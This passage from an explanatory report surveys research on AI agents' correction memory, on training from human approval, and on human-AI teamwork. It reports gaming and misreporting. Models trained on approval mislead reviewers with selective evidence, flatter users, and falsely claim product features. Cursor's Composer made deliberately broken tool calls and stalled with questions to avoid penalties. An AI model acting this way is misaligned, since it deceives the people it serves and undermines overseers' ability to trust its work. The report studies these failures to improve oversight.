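The feedback in this experiment was never wrong, because it came from the program that graded the tasks. Office reviewers miss errors and sometimes "correct" work that was fine. The agents were also told never to contradict a rule marked as verified, which is sensible when the rule is right but would make them keep following a reviewer's mistake. Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. They have released their data, but they ran each condition only once, and no independent replication appears to have been published yet.

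A bigger problem is that the same 97 tasks came back every round. After a failure, the agent had to copy the correct actions word for word into its rule, and the software rejected any rule that left out a decisive value, so the solution was already in memory when the task returned. Tablan and colleagues reply that the memory was not just a store of answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and the agent had to recognise that a rule applied. That is fair, but it only addresses variation within the same task.

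The researchers' first-round figures suggest that little carried over from one task to another. By the time an agent reached the later tasks in that round, its memory held lessons from most of the others. Yet the corrected Mistral Large agent solved 9 tasks, compared with 6 for its control, and the corrected Claude Sonnet 5 agent solved 26, compared with 22 for its control. The researchers suspect this is because each task in the benchmark depends largely on its own rule.

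They did show that the rules are useful to a different model. They froze each model's memory and gave it to the other. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's rules, compared with 17.0% with its own. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's rules. A company that changes models might therefore keep much of what its reviewers have taught. But the tasks were still the same 97, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rules would help with other tasks.

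A fairer test would freeze the memory and then set new tasks that call for the same rules in different circumstances. It would also include an assistant that starts each new task with no memory, and use corrections from real reviewers. *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) included new tasks and a no-memory comparison, but its reviewers were simulated. An agent failed one task, received feedback until its work passed, and then attempted a different task. On 100 pairs of insurance and consulting tasks, it succeeded on 42 of the second tasks with no memory, 23 with a record of the failed attempt, and 67 with the full record, including the repair.

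The correction added 25 points compared with starting fresh. The difference between the last two figures is 44 points because it also includes 19 points that undid damage caused by the memory of the failure. A short list of procedures did nearly as well as the full record, with 64 successes. Much of what transferred seems to have been the tasks' common routine of opening a ticket, acting, and closing the ticket. With the full record, violations of this routine fell from 55 to 2 after the repair.

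On 100 pairs of banking, law and consulting tasks from another benchmark, corrected memories brought no clear benefit. The agent succeeded on 47 with no memory and 45 with the full corrected record. When it also had the files from the first task, it succeeded on 44 with no memory and 41 with the corrected record. In one pair, a reviewer had approved discounting future cash flows over full years, but the next request asked for mid-year discounting. The agent calculated both versions but wrongly submitted the full-year one.

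Corrections about personal working habits seem to transfer more dependably to new tasks. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to correct agents on one set of tasks, then froze the memory and tested the agents on others. Their system stores each correction with its scope and exceptions and, where possible, adds an automatic check that the agent has obeyed it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark, the share of steps that broke a user's preference fell from 100% without memory to 39% with the system, while the task score barely changed (77.8 to 78.5). In a separate trial on coding tasks with more general feedback, the same model's first-attempt score rose only from 37.0 to 38.6.

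The automatic checks matter because an agent may find the right note and still not follow it. Zhou and colleagues took 29 preference checks from one programmer's history of correcting coding agents. Six models broke 68% of these preferences with no rules, 57.5% with Mem0, an ordinary memory system, and 45% when given every rule in full. Scoped rules with checks reduced this to 30%. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a similar problem with facts. The retrieved notes contained the correct value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. A manager who sees a correction in the assistant's memory therefore cannot assume that the assistant will follow it.

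### Questions before acting, corrections afterwards

People also change their minds. Liang and colleagues studied assistants that learn an individual's preferences in two ways, by asking before they act and by receiving a correction after a mistake. Asking helps when the assistant can detect that information is missing. If a new customer asks for "my usual delivery option" and the memory is empty, the assistant can ask which one she means and avoid a wrong order. But if the memory contains "prefers courier" and she has since switched to collecting parcels herself, the assistant sends a courier without asking. It can then learn that the note is out of date only if she corrects it.

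Their mathematical argument counts mistakes over T requests. Suppose a share γ of the requests is ambiguous and the user's preferences change K times. The assistant may ask k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question divides the remaining possibilities into m equal groups. Up to constant factors, the expected number of mistakes is then at most

K + γT / m^k.

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, 200 of them ambiguous, and the user's preferences change three times. With two questions that each have four equally likely answers, the second term is 200/16, or about 12, and the changes add about 3. Without questions, mistakes on ambiguous requests grow in proportion to the number of those requests. Without corrections, a single change can cause mistakes for as long as the assistant uses the old note. The small K term depends on the user noticing the first mistake after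 every change, her correction revealing the right action, and the assistant storing it properly.

Liang and colleagues tested how well assistants learn and remember preferences, using simulated users of a household robot and an online shop. The assistants first learned each user's preferences, then took a test on new requests without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences and repeated both steps. In the household tasks, the assistant that could only ask questions fell from 54% on the first test to 36% on the second, below the 45% of an assistant with no memory. Once it had written confident notes, it rarely asked anything, even while it was systematically wrong. The assistant that learned only from corrections scored 68% on both tests, and one that could both ask questions and learn from corrections scored 71% and then 69%.

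In the shop, the question-only assistant handled the change better. It scored 56% on the second test, compared with 27% for the assistant with no memory and 70% for the one that used both questions and corrections. Overall, questions added little to the final scores once corrections were available. They mainly spared users early mistakes, which matters a good deal if a mistake means sending money to the wrong account.

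### How stored rules go wrong

A rule stored in an assistant's memory can become outdated within a month. For example, a shop might require approval for refunds above £50 during a suspected fraud. If the rule is saved without an end date, it may remain in memory after the fraud is over. TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it, which prevents accidental deletion but also keeps rules that people have forgotten. *When Does Memory Help?* tested the effect of outdated records by planting them in memory. The harm was statistically clear for only one memory design, in a small pilot. Another design used a language model to choose what to store, and it accepted corrupted records that fixed patterns had rejected.

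Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested assistants with 10 memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions. Some assistants gave outdated values. They had particular trouble with questions that depend on the whole history of changes, such as how often a budget has been revised. Performance on these questions collapsed as updates accumulated, even when the model was given the full history.

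When a team shares one memory, its members' corrections can also conflict. If the fraud specialist writes "ask for proof of purchase above £50" and the customer-care lead writes "don't ask regular customers for proof", what the assistant does may depend on which note the search returns first. If the newest note always wins, the two colleagues can overwrite each other indefinitely without knowing it. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping each user's notes separate, so one person's correction never affects anyone else's work. Spark shares its notes and has automatic routines that reconcile conflicts. None of the experiments described here had colleagues give one assistant opposing corrections, so it is unknown how well such routines would settle a real disagreement. The closest evidence is Zhu and colleagues' finding that similar entries, including other people's values for the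 same item, can crowd out the right one. An assistant that serves several clients might therefore quote the wrong client's budget.

The discounting mistake came from applying a rule too widely. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same risk in code repair, where a shared memory can put a rule learned from one type of bug into the prompts for unrelated types. Zhang and Lin suggest storing with each rule the requirement that justified it and the inputs it depended on, so that the assistant can check whether they still hold. They have not yet tested this. Tablan and colleagues have their agent combine look-alike cases into one branching rule, such as "if the sale item is faulty, refund it; if the customer has changed her mind, offer an exchange". This works as long as someone has corrected both kinds of case. A single correction about a jacket that didn't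 fit gives the assistant no indication that faulty goods are an exception.

Memories also lose detail when a model summarises them to save space, a step known as compaction. In the experiments of *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), which argues for storing facts as separate entries, compaction destroyed 60% of the facts and 54% of the project's constraints. No error message appeared, and the model used reasonable-looking defaults instead. For the shop, "no refunds on sale items except faulty ones, up to £80" might shrink to "be careful with refunds on sale items", and the assistant would keep answering fluently. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) warns that an agent may also replace a lost memory with a wrong reconstruction.

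Upgrading the model can cause losses too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained a memory by rewriting it, the memory lost facts it had previously kept, while memories that stored entries separately and searched them were nearly unaffected. They also describe a way to find which part of a memory has failed. They first bypass the search and give the assistant the right entries from the memory. If the answer is now correct, the search was at fault. If it is still wrong, they supply the original conversation instead. A correct answer then means the memory lost or garbled the information when saving it. If the assistant still gets it wrong with the original correction in its input, improving the memory won't help.

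## When does human approval teach the wrong lesson?

Changing a model's parameters and writing notes in its memory both rely on a person's response to the work. If that response doesn't reliably show whether the work was right, the assistant can learn something false from either method.

Work can be correct, approved by a person, or scored highly by a training program without being the other two. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates the three because developers want correctness, ask people for approval, and train on a score. Experts with unlimited time could come close to measuring correctness, but consulting them on every answer would cost too much, so developers settle for quicker judgements. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in ways its trainers did not want.

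### A confident wrong summary

Suppose an assistant summarises refund cases for a reviewer. A customer has returned a jacket that was on sale, so the shop owes her no refund, but the order only shows a discount code. The assistant might write either of two summaries:

- "Full-price item, returned within 30 days. Refund £80." This is confident and wrong.
- "This may be a sale item. I couldn't identify the discount code, so please check before refunding." This is hesitant and right.

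The hesitant summary is right and the confident one is wrong, but the hesitant one gives the reviewer more work. Suppose she approves the hesitant summary 60% of the time and the confident one 80% of the time. If an approval earns +1 and a rejection −1, the hesitant summary earns an average reward of 0.2 and the confident one 0.6. Before training, the assistant writes the hesitant summary in 80% of such cases.

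The RLHF objective subtracts a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The wrong summary's reward is 0.4 higher than the right one's, so its odds against the right one grow by a factor of e^(0.4/β). A smaller β means stronger training pressure and a larger factor.

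| Training pressure | Correct summaries | Approved summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 64% |
| Light (β = 1) | 73% | 65% |
| Moderate (β = 0.2) | 35% | 73% |
| Strong (β = 0.1) | 7% | 79% |

A manager who watches only the approval rate would see steady improvement. But the rate would be rising because training made the assistant cater more to the reviewer's unchanged preference for confident summaries.

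Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. For any such yes-or-no behaviour, training changes its probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the probability before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over answers with and without the behaviour, and Z is the average over all answers. The term p(1 − p) is close to zero when the original model almost always or almost never shows the behaviour. Training on a biased reward therefore does most damage where the model was unsure, and those are the cases in which a manager most needs the reviewer's judgement.

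The researchers then measured how often reward models favour answers that agree with a mistaken user. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess or challenge, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The researchers also tested drawing several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and rarer on the rest. So optimising for the score isn't harmful in itself, since it favoured truthful answers on most of these prompts.

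### Approval before the outcome is known

People often have to approve something before they know how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that helped shoppers choose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. During training, a language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers trained one chatbot on choices the simulated customer made right after the conversations, and another on choices it made after finding out whether the purchase met its requirements.

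They then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. At the end of the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate approval and 3.69 for the other. Once the buyers learnt what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first and 23% with the second. The researchers also scored each shopper's result, with 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. Customers of the first chatbot averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing.

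In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group examined what these models told customers. When the chatbot had no information about a feature the customer wanted, the original model claimed 20.9% of the time that the cheapest product had it. After training for immediate satisfaction, the figure was 84.5%. When the chatbot had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate how likely it considered each claim to be. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between these estimates and what the model told customers, and had not made the estimates much worse. These were small models trained only for customer satisfaction, so a commercial assistant with many training signals might change much less.

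### A disputed experiment on human reviewers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers used 250 questions for each task and paid participants more for correct judgements.

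For the reading task, the model learned from two reward models, one based on general chatbot preferences and the other on judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, it was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people had made in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
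|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard. The model had become better at supporting wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a reviewer wrote.

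Later work has weakened the reading result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still earn a high score with a plausible argument.

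When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They then put the missing-text problems back and kept the other changes. The model learnt little, but the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy did not return, so missing text can't be the whole explanation for it. They reran only the reading task with the general reward, and did not repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short.

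Wen's team answers in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that such truncation is common in popular training software. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The original experiment is poor evidence about a developer who gives both models the full text, and is more relevant to an office where reviewers see the assistant's explanation but not the records behind it. Kongsilp's simulated customers were in that position when they thanked an agent for changes it had never made.

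### How Composer avoided bad scores

A model can also raise its score without convincing anyone if the program that turns people's responses into rewards has a gap. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer, the coding agent that Cursor trains on its users' responses.

Cursor's model Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

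A simplified calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and a discarded attempt effectively earns 0. An attempt with probability p of success earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. Training makes such attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, the other actions become more likely, including the broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company discovered the problem.

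In the second case, Composer learnt to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never scored another question lower than a risky edit. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function to stop it, but hasn't published the new formula.

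Cursor deliberately gave its Tab model a reward of 0 for staying silent, and this worked as intended. A programmer who is typing loses little if no suggestion appears. The same reward can be wrong for a product that makes edits on request, because a programmer who gets no edit still needs one.

### ChatGPT's over-agreeable update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

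The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, newer data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. This early assessment includes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it does not show that the ratings alone caused the problem.

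Ratings also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI usually tests a model on a small share of users and tracks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. These tests looked good, as did most of the automatic evaluations, but no evaluation used in the release decision specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. If training teaches a model to please users, a test of whether users are pleased is unlikely to reveal the fault.

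OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

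### When reviewers tire

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewer fatigue could start a feedback loop that widens the gap between approval and correctness. A reviewer who has approved requests all day pays less attention and starts accepting explanations because they are fluent. The developer counts her approvals as successes and trains the agent on them. The agent then produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim, so she checks them even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its steps is uneven.

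| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Reviewers lose attention during long supervision | Observed in other automated work, and reported by users of coding agents |
| Tired reviewers approve fluent work they would once have rejected | Plausible. People do mistake fluency for accuracy, but that doesn't show that fatigue makes them do it more |
| Developers use approvals as a training signal | Observed at Cursor and OpenAI |
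| Training on approval makes work more pleasing without making it better | Observed in the shopping experiment, and in OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. Neither involved tired reviewers |
| The new style weakens scrutiny further, and the cycle repeats | Conjecture |

The second step matters because a higher approval rate does not by itself teach the model anything bad. If the tired reviewer in the refund example approves both kinds of summary 95% of the time, their average rewards are equal and training favours neither. She has stopped correcting the assistant, but she pushes it in the wrong direction only if fatigue makes her approve the confident summary more often than the hesitant one.

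Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a company could look for the loop by tracking whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show more signs of fatigue. A correlation would not prove that training caused the change, since a busy week of simple cases might explain both the fatigue and the change in output. A stronger test would be to train two copies of an agent, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from tired reviewers, and compare their mistakes.

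### What can correct the signal

Cursor's developers argue that real users provide some protection against cheating. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need their work done and are less forgiving, so in Cursor's view each attempt to cheat amounts to a bug report. The argument is reasonable for a coding agent that keeps asking questions and writes no code. But Jackson and colleagues add the condition that the reward must truly capture what users want. Users can also punish only the failures they notice. The shoppers rated the misleading chatbot 3.74 out of 5, and ChatGPT's test users liked the flattering model.

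A company can also check approvals against what happened later and put the result into the reward. This need not cover every case. Suppose the reviewer in the refund example opens the full order record in a random share q of cases, and there always approves the right summary and rejects the wrong one. The confident summary then keeps its advantage only while

0.2(1 − q) > q,

or in other words while she checks fewer than one case in six. If its advantage on unchecked cases were 50 percentage points instead of 20, she would have to check one in three. The assistant must also have no way to tell which cases she will check, or it could learn to be accurate only in those.

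Some errors never produce an observable outcome. A customer who receives a refund she wasn't owed has no reason to complain, so someone has to check the order record to find the mistake. Other outcomes arrive too late. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, and Cursor trains mainly on responses to the current version of the model. If evidence about a decision takes three months to arrive, the version that made it will have been replaced long before. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. That will help when the result is easy to judge, but a long task also gives the user more to inspect.

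Liang, Hu and colleagues avoid the delay by having a language model simulate the outcome. In their shop, the simulation could use a table of each product's real features, but few workplaces have such complete records. They acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not be enough for processes with many stages.

A third reply is to rely on expert corrections, which carry more information than ratings. With the refund summaries, this works if the expert has seen the order. An expert who sees only the summary is judging its style too, and one who shares the user's misconception will confirm it. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but in many offices the employee who gives an agent a task usually approves the result.

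Even good written feedback can lead to reward hacking once a program turns it into a score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. The developers first rewarded the model for covering the points that people had raised, and it wrote an excessive number of critiques to cover more of them. They then penalised irrelevant points too, but after longer training the model began repeating identical critiques, and its judgements got worse while its critique score rose. In response, the developers had the scoring program check for repetition before comparing the critiques.

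AI critiques can help human reviewers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which people who saw a model's critiques caught more bugs in code than people who worked unaided. But a reviewer may find the critique just as hard to judge as the code. One proposal is to have another AI criticise the critique. The reviewer must then choose between two arguments, either of which may be confidently stated but wrong.

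## How should people and AI divide the work?

Plans for supervising an assistant usually assume that a person and an AI will do better together than apart, which can mean either augmentation or synergy. Augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than either would alone. Synergy is also commonly called "complementarity", as in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026).

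Suppose a clerk decides 75 of 100 refund requests correctly by herself and 83 with an AI's help. The AI has augmented her work. But if the AI would have decided 85 correctly on its own, there is no synergy, because the clerk and the AI together made more mistakes than the AI alone would have.

### How combinations perform on average

The largest review of the evidence, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 effect sizes (each the result of one comparison) from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did worse on average than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18).

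The letter g stands for Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread of the scores:

g = J · (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for overestimation in small samples. Dividing by s lets researchers combine results measured in seconds, exam marks or error rates.

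If unassisted staff average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means assisted staff average about 75. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person would do better than about 70% of unassisted people. On the same scale, a g of −0.35 means a person and an AI working together average 3.5 points less than the better of the two working alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, found the same pattern in 106 experiments, mostly with older systems that classified things and did not generate text. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The two reviews share almost no studies, so the shortfall is not limited to one generation of technology.

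How well people and AI perform together depends on which is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the breakdown from the 2024 review. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was stronger, the combination did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In the 2026 review, people gained most from an AI that was better than they were. These results are compatible, because a strong AI can greatly improve a weaker person's performance while the person adds little to the AI's.

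One reason to treat the averages with caution is that AI agents searched for the studies in the 2026 review, selected them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the selection decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It also checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

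More than 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular office. Gains over people alone were larger in smaller experiments, so 0.53 may be too high. The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The benchmark is the better of two measured scores, which favours whichever party got lucky in that experiment and would make the shortfall look slightly larger than it is.

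### How a reviewer can lower the score

Adding even a careful reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose an AI decides 100 cases and gets 85 right. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 6 of the 15 errors, but she also changes 8 of the right answers to wrong ones. That leaves 85 + 6 − 8 = 83 right answers.

In general, if the AI is right on a share a of cases, and the reviewer repairs a share r of its errors and spoils a share s of its right answers, the final accuracy is

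a + (1 − a)r − as.

Review improves accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than as, where a is the share of answers that are right before review, r is the share of errors the reviewer repairs, and s is the share of right answers she spoils. In the example, 85 answers are right and 15 are wrong. The reviewer repairs 40% of the errors and spoils about 9% of the right answers, so she fixes 6 answers and spoils about 8. To keep accuracy from falling, she would have to be at least 5.7 times as likely to repair an error as to spoil a right answer.

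This gets harder as the AI improves. The table shows how many right answers a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors can make wrong before she adds more errors than she removes.

| AI accuracy | Errors in 100 cases | Errors repaired | Right answers she can spoil and break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| 85% | 15 | 6 | 6 of 85 (7%) |
| 95% | 5 | 2 | 2 of 95 (2%) |
| 99% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 of 99 (0.4%) |

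If a company upgrades its assistant but keeps the same review procedure, a useful check could therefore become harmful, even if the reviewer works as well as before.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the counts needed to do this sum for real clinicians. It collects seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. In three of the seven, clinicians with the AI outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. The table compares one of the failures, on heart recordings (ECGs), with one of the successes, on videos of bowel lesions.

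| | Heart recordings | Bowel videos |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 59% | 77% |
| AI alone | 70% | 73% |
| Together | 66% | 80% |
| AI errors repaired | 72 of 252 (29%) | 1,199 of 2,865 (42%) |
| Right AI answers spoiled | 102 of 588 (17%) | 424 of 7,715 (5%) |

On the heart recordings, the AI raised the clinicians' accuracy by 7 percentage points, and they lowered the AI's by 4. The AI in that study was simulated, whereas the bowel study used a real product. (The heart counts add up to twice what 21 clinicians reading 20 recordings each would produce, so the percentages are safer to use than the totals.)

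Campagner and colleagues prove a simple condition for synergy. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final answer differs from the AI's only when the person initially disagreed with it. Then the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. When clinicians stuck to their own diagnosis against the AI's, they were right 71 of 173 times on the heart recordings and 954 of 1,205 times on the bowel videos.

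In the four studies without synergy, Campagner and colleagues' counts show that clinicians lost far more by ignoring the AI's good advice than by following its bad advice. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who had started with the right diagnosis switched to the AI's only 9–15% of the time. When the AI was right, clinicians who had started with a wrong diagnosis kept it 59–84% of the time. This may be partly because they had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The counts suggest a different explanation from the paper's "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. People do sometimes follow an AI's bad advice, which is called automation bias, and a reviewer who starts from the AI's answer may be more prone to it.

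### Doctors who scored below the AI they used

The best-known example of the shortfall with a language model is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with their usual reference sources, or with those sources and GPT-4. Experts scored the reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

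Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial does not rule out a modest benefit, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from −4 to 8 points. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a physician cannot easily tell when the AI is right. A program that marks a suspicious spot on an image is easier to use, because the physician can look at the spot.

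Later trials have had better results. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently. The AI then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance.

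The AI alone scored 90%. Neither group scored higher, and their differences from the AI could be due to chance. The designed workflow produced clear augmentation but no sign of synergy. The clinicians, cases and AI system all differed from those in the earlier trial, so the workflow may not be the only reason for the improvement.

The kind of task may matter too. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, and they took about two minutes longer per case. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports larger gains with a newer model. After 42 orthopaedic physicians saw Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggestions, diagnostic accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among intermediate-rank physicians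 and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. They diagnosed the same 40 cases both times, so some of the gain could come from seeing the cases a second time.

In these trials, "AI alone" meant an AI that received a finished written case. Someone had already questioned the patient, chosen the tests and decided which details belonged in the summary. The results therefore don't show that a hospital would do better without doctors. The AI outperformed doctors at one part of the job after people had done another part, and that is a reason to consider the parts separately.

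### Four stages of a job

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a way to divide work between people and machines in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), a paper on the design of systems such as air traffic control. They divided a job into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each of these four stages to a different degree.

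For decisions and actions, they used a ten-level scale. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4, it lists the options, narrows them down, or recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, which is known as having a person in the loop. At level 6, it gives her a limited time to veto before it goes ahead, which is known as having a person on the loop. At higher levels, it acts first and tells her afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without regard to her.

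The designer chooses a level of automation by first considering how it will affect the person using it. Automation may reduce her workload, but it may also make her complacent, leave her unaware of what is happening, or let her skills fade. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. Parasuraman and colleagues were more willing to recommend high automation for gathering and analysing information than for risky decisions.

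Here is one way to apply the model to refund requests.

| Stage | Work involved | Possible division |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Find the order, payment, return record and messages | The AI collects them and links each statement to the original record |
| Analysing | Establish whether the item was on sale, came back in time or was faulty | The AI checks dates and prices, and the clerk examines photographs of damage |
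| Deciding | Choose a refund, an exchange or a refusal | The AI decides small routine claims, and the clerk decides damage claims and large sums |
| Acting | Send the money and write to the customer | Software pays up to a fixed limit, and the clerk releases larger payments |

This gives the clerk whole pieces of work to do instead of having her reread everything the AI has done. "The human makes the final decision" is still an incomplete description of a job. If the AI's summary lists a sale jacket as "full-price", the clerk may decide correctly on the facts in front of her and still pay a refund that the shop doesn't owe. The links to the original records let her check those facts.

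The 2026 review gives this approach some support. Experiments in which the person and the AI divided the labour, for example by handling different subtasks, showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) than other experiments. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat these results as exploratory. Researchers may also have chosen to divide the labour in tasks that were easy to divide, and those tasks may suit collaboration for other reasons. Testing whether the division itself helps would require randomly assigning groups to do the same task with or without it.

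### Sorting mammograms

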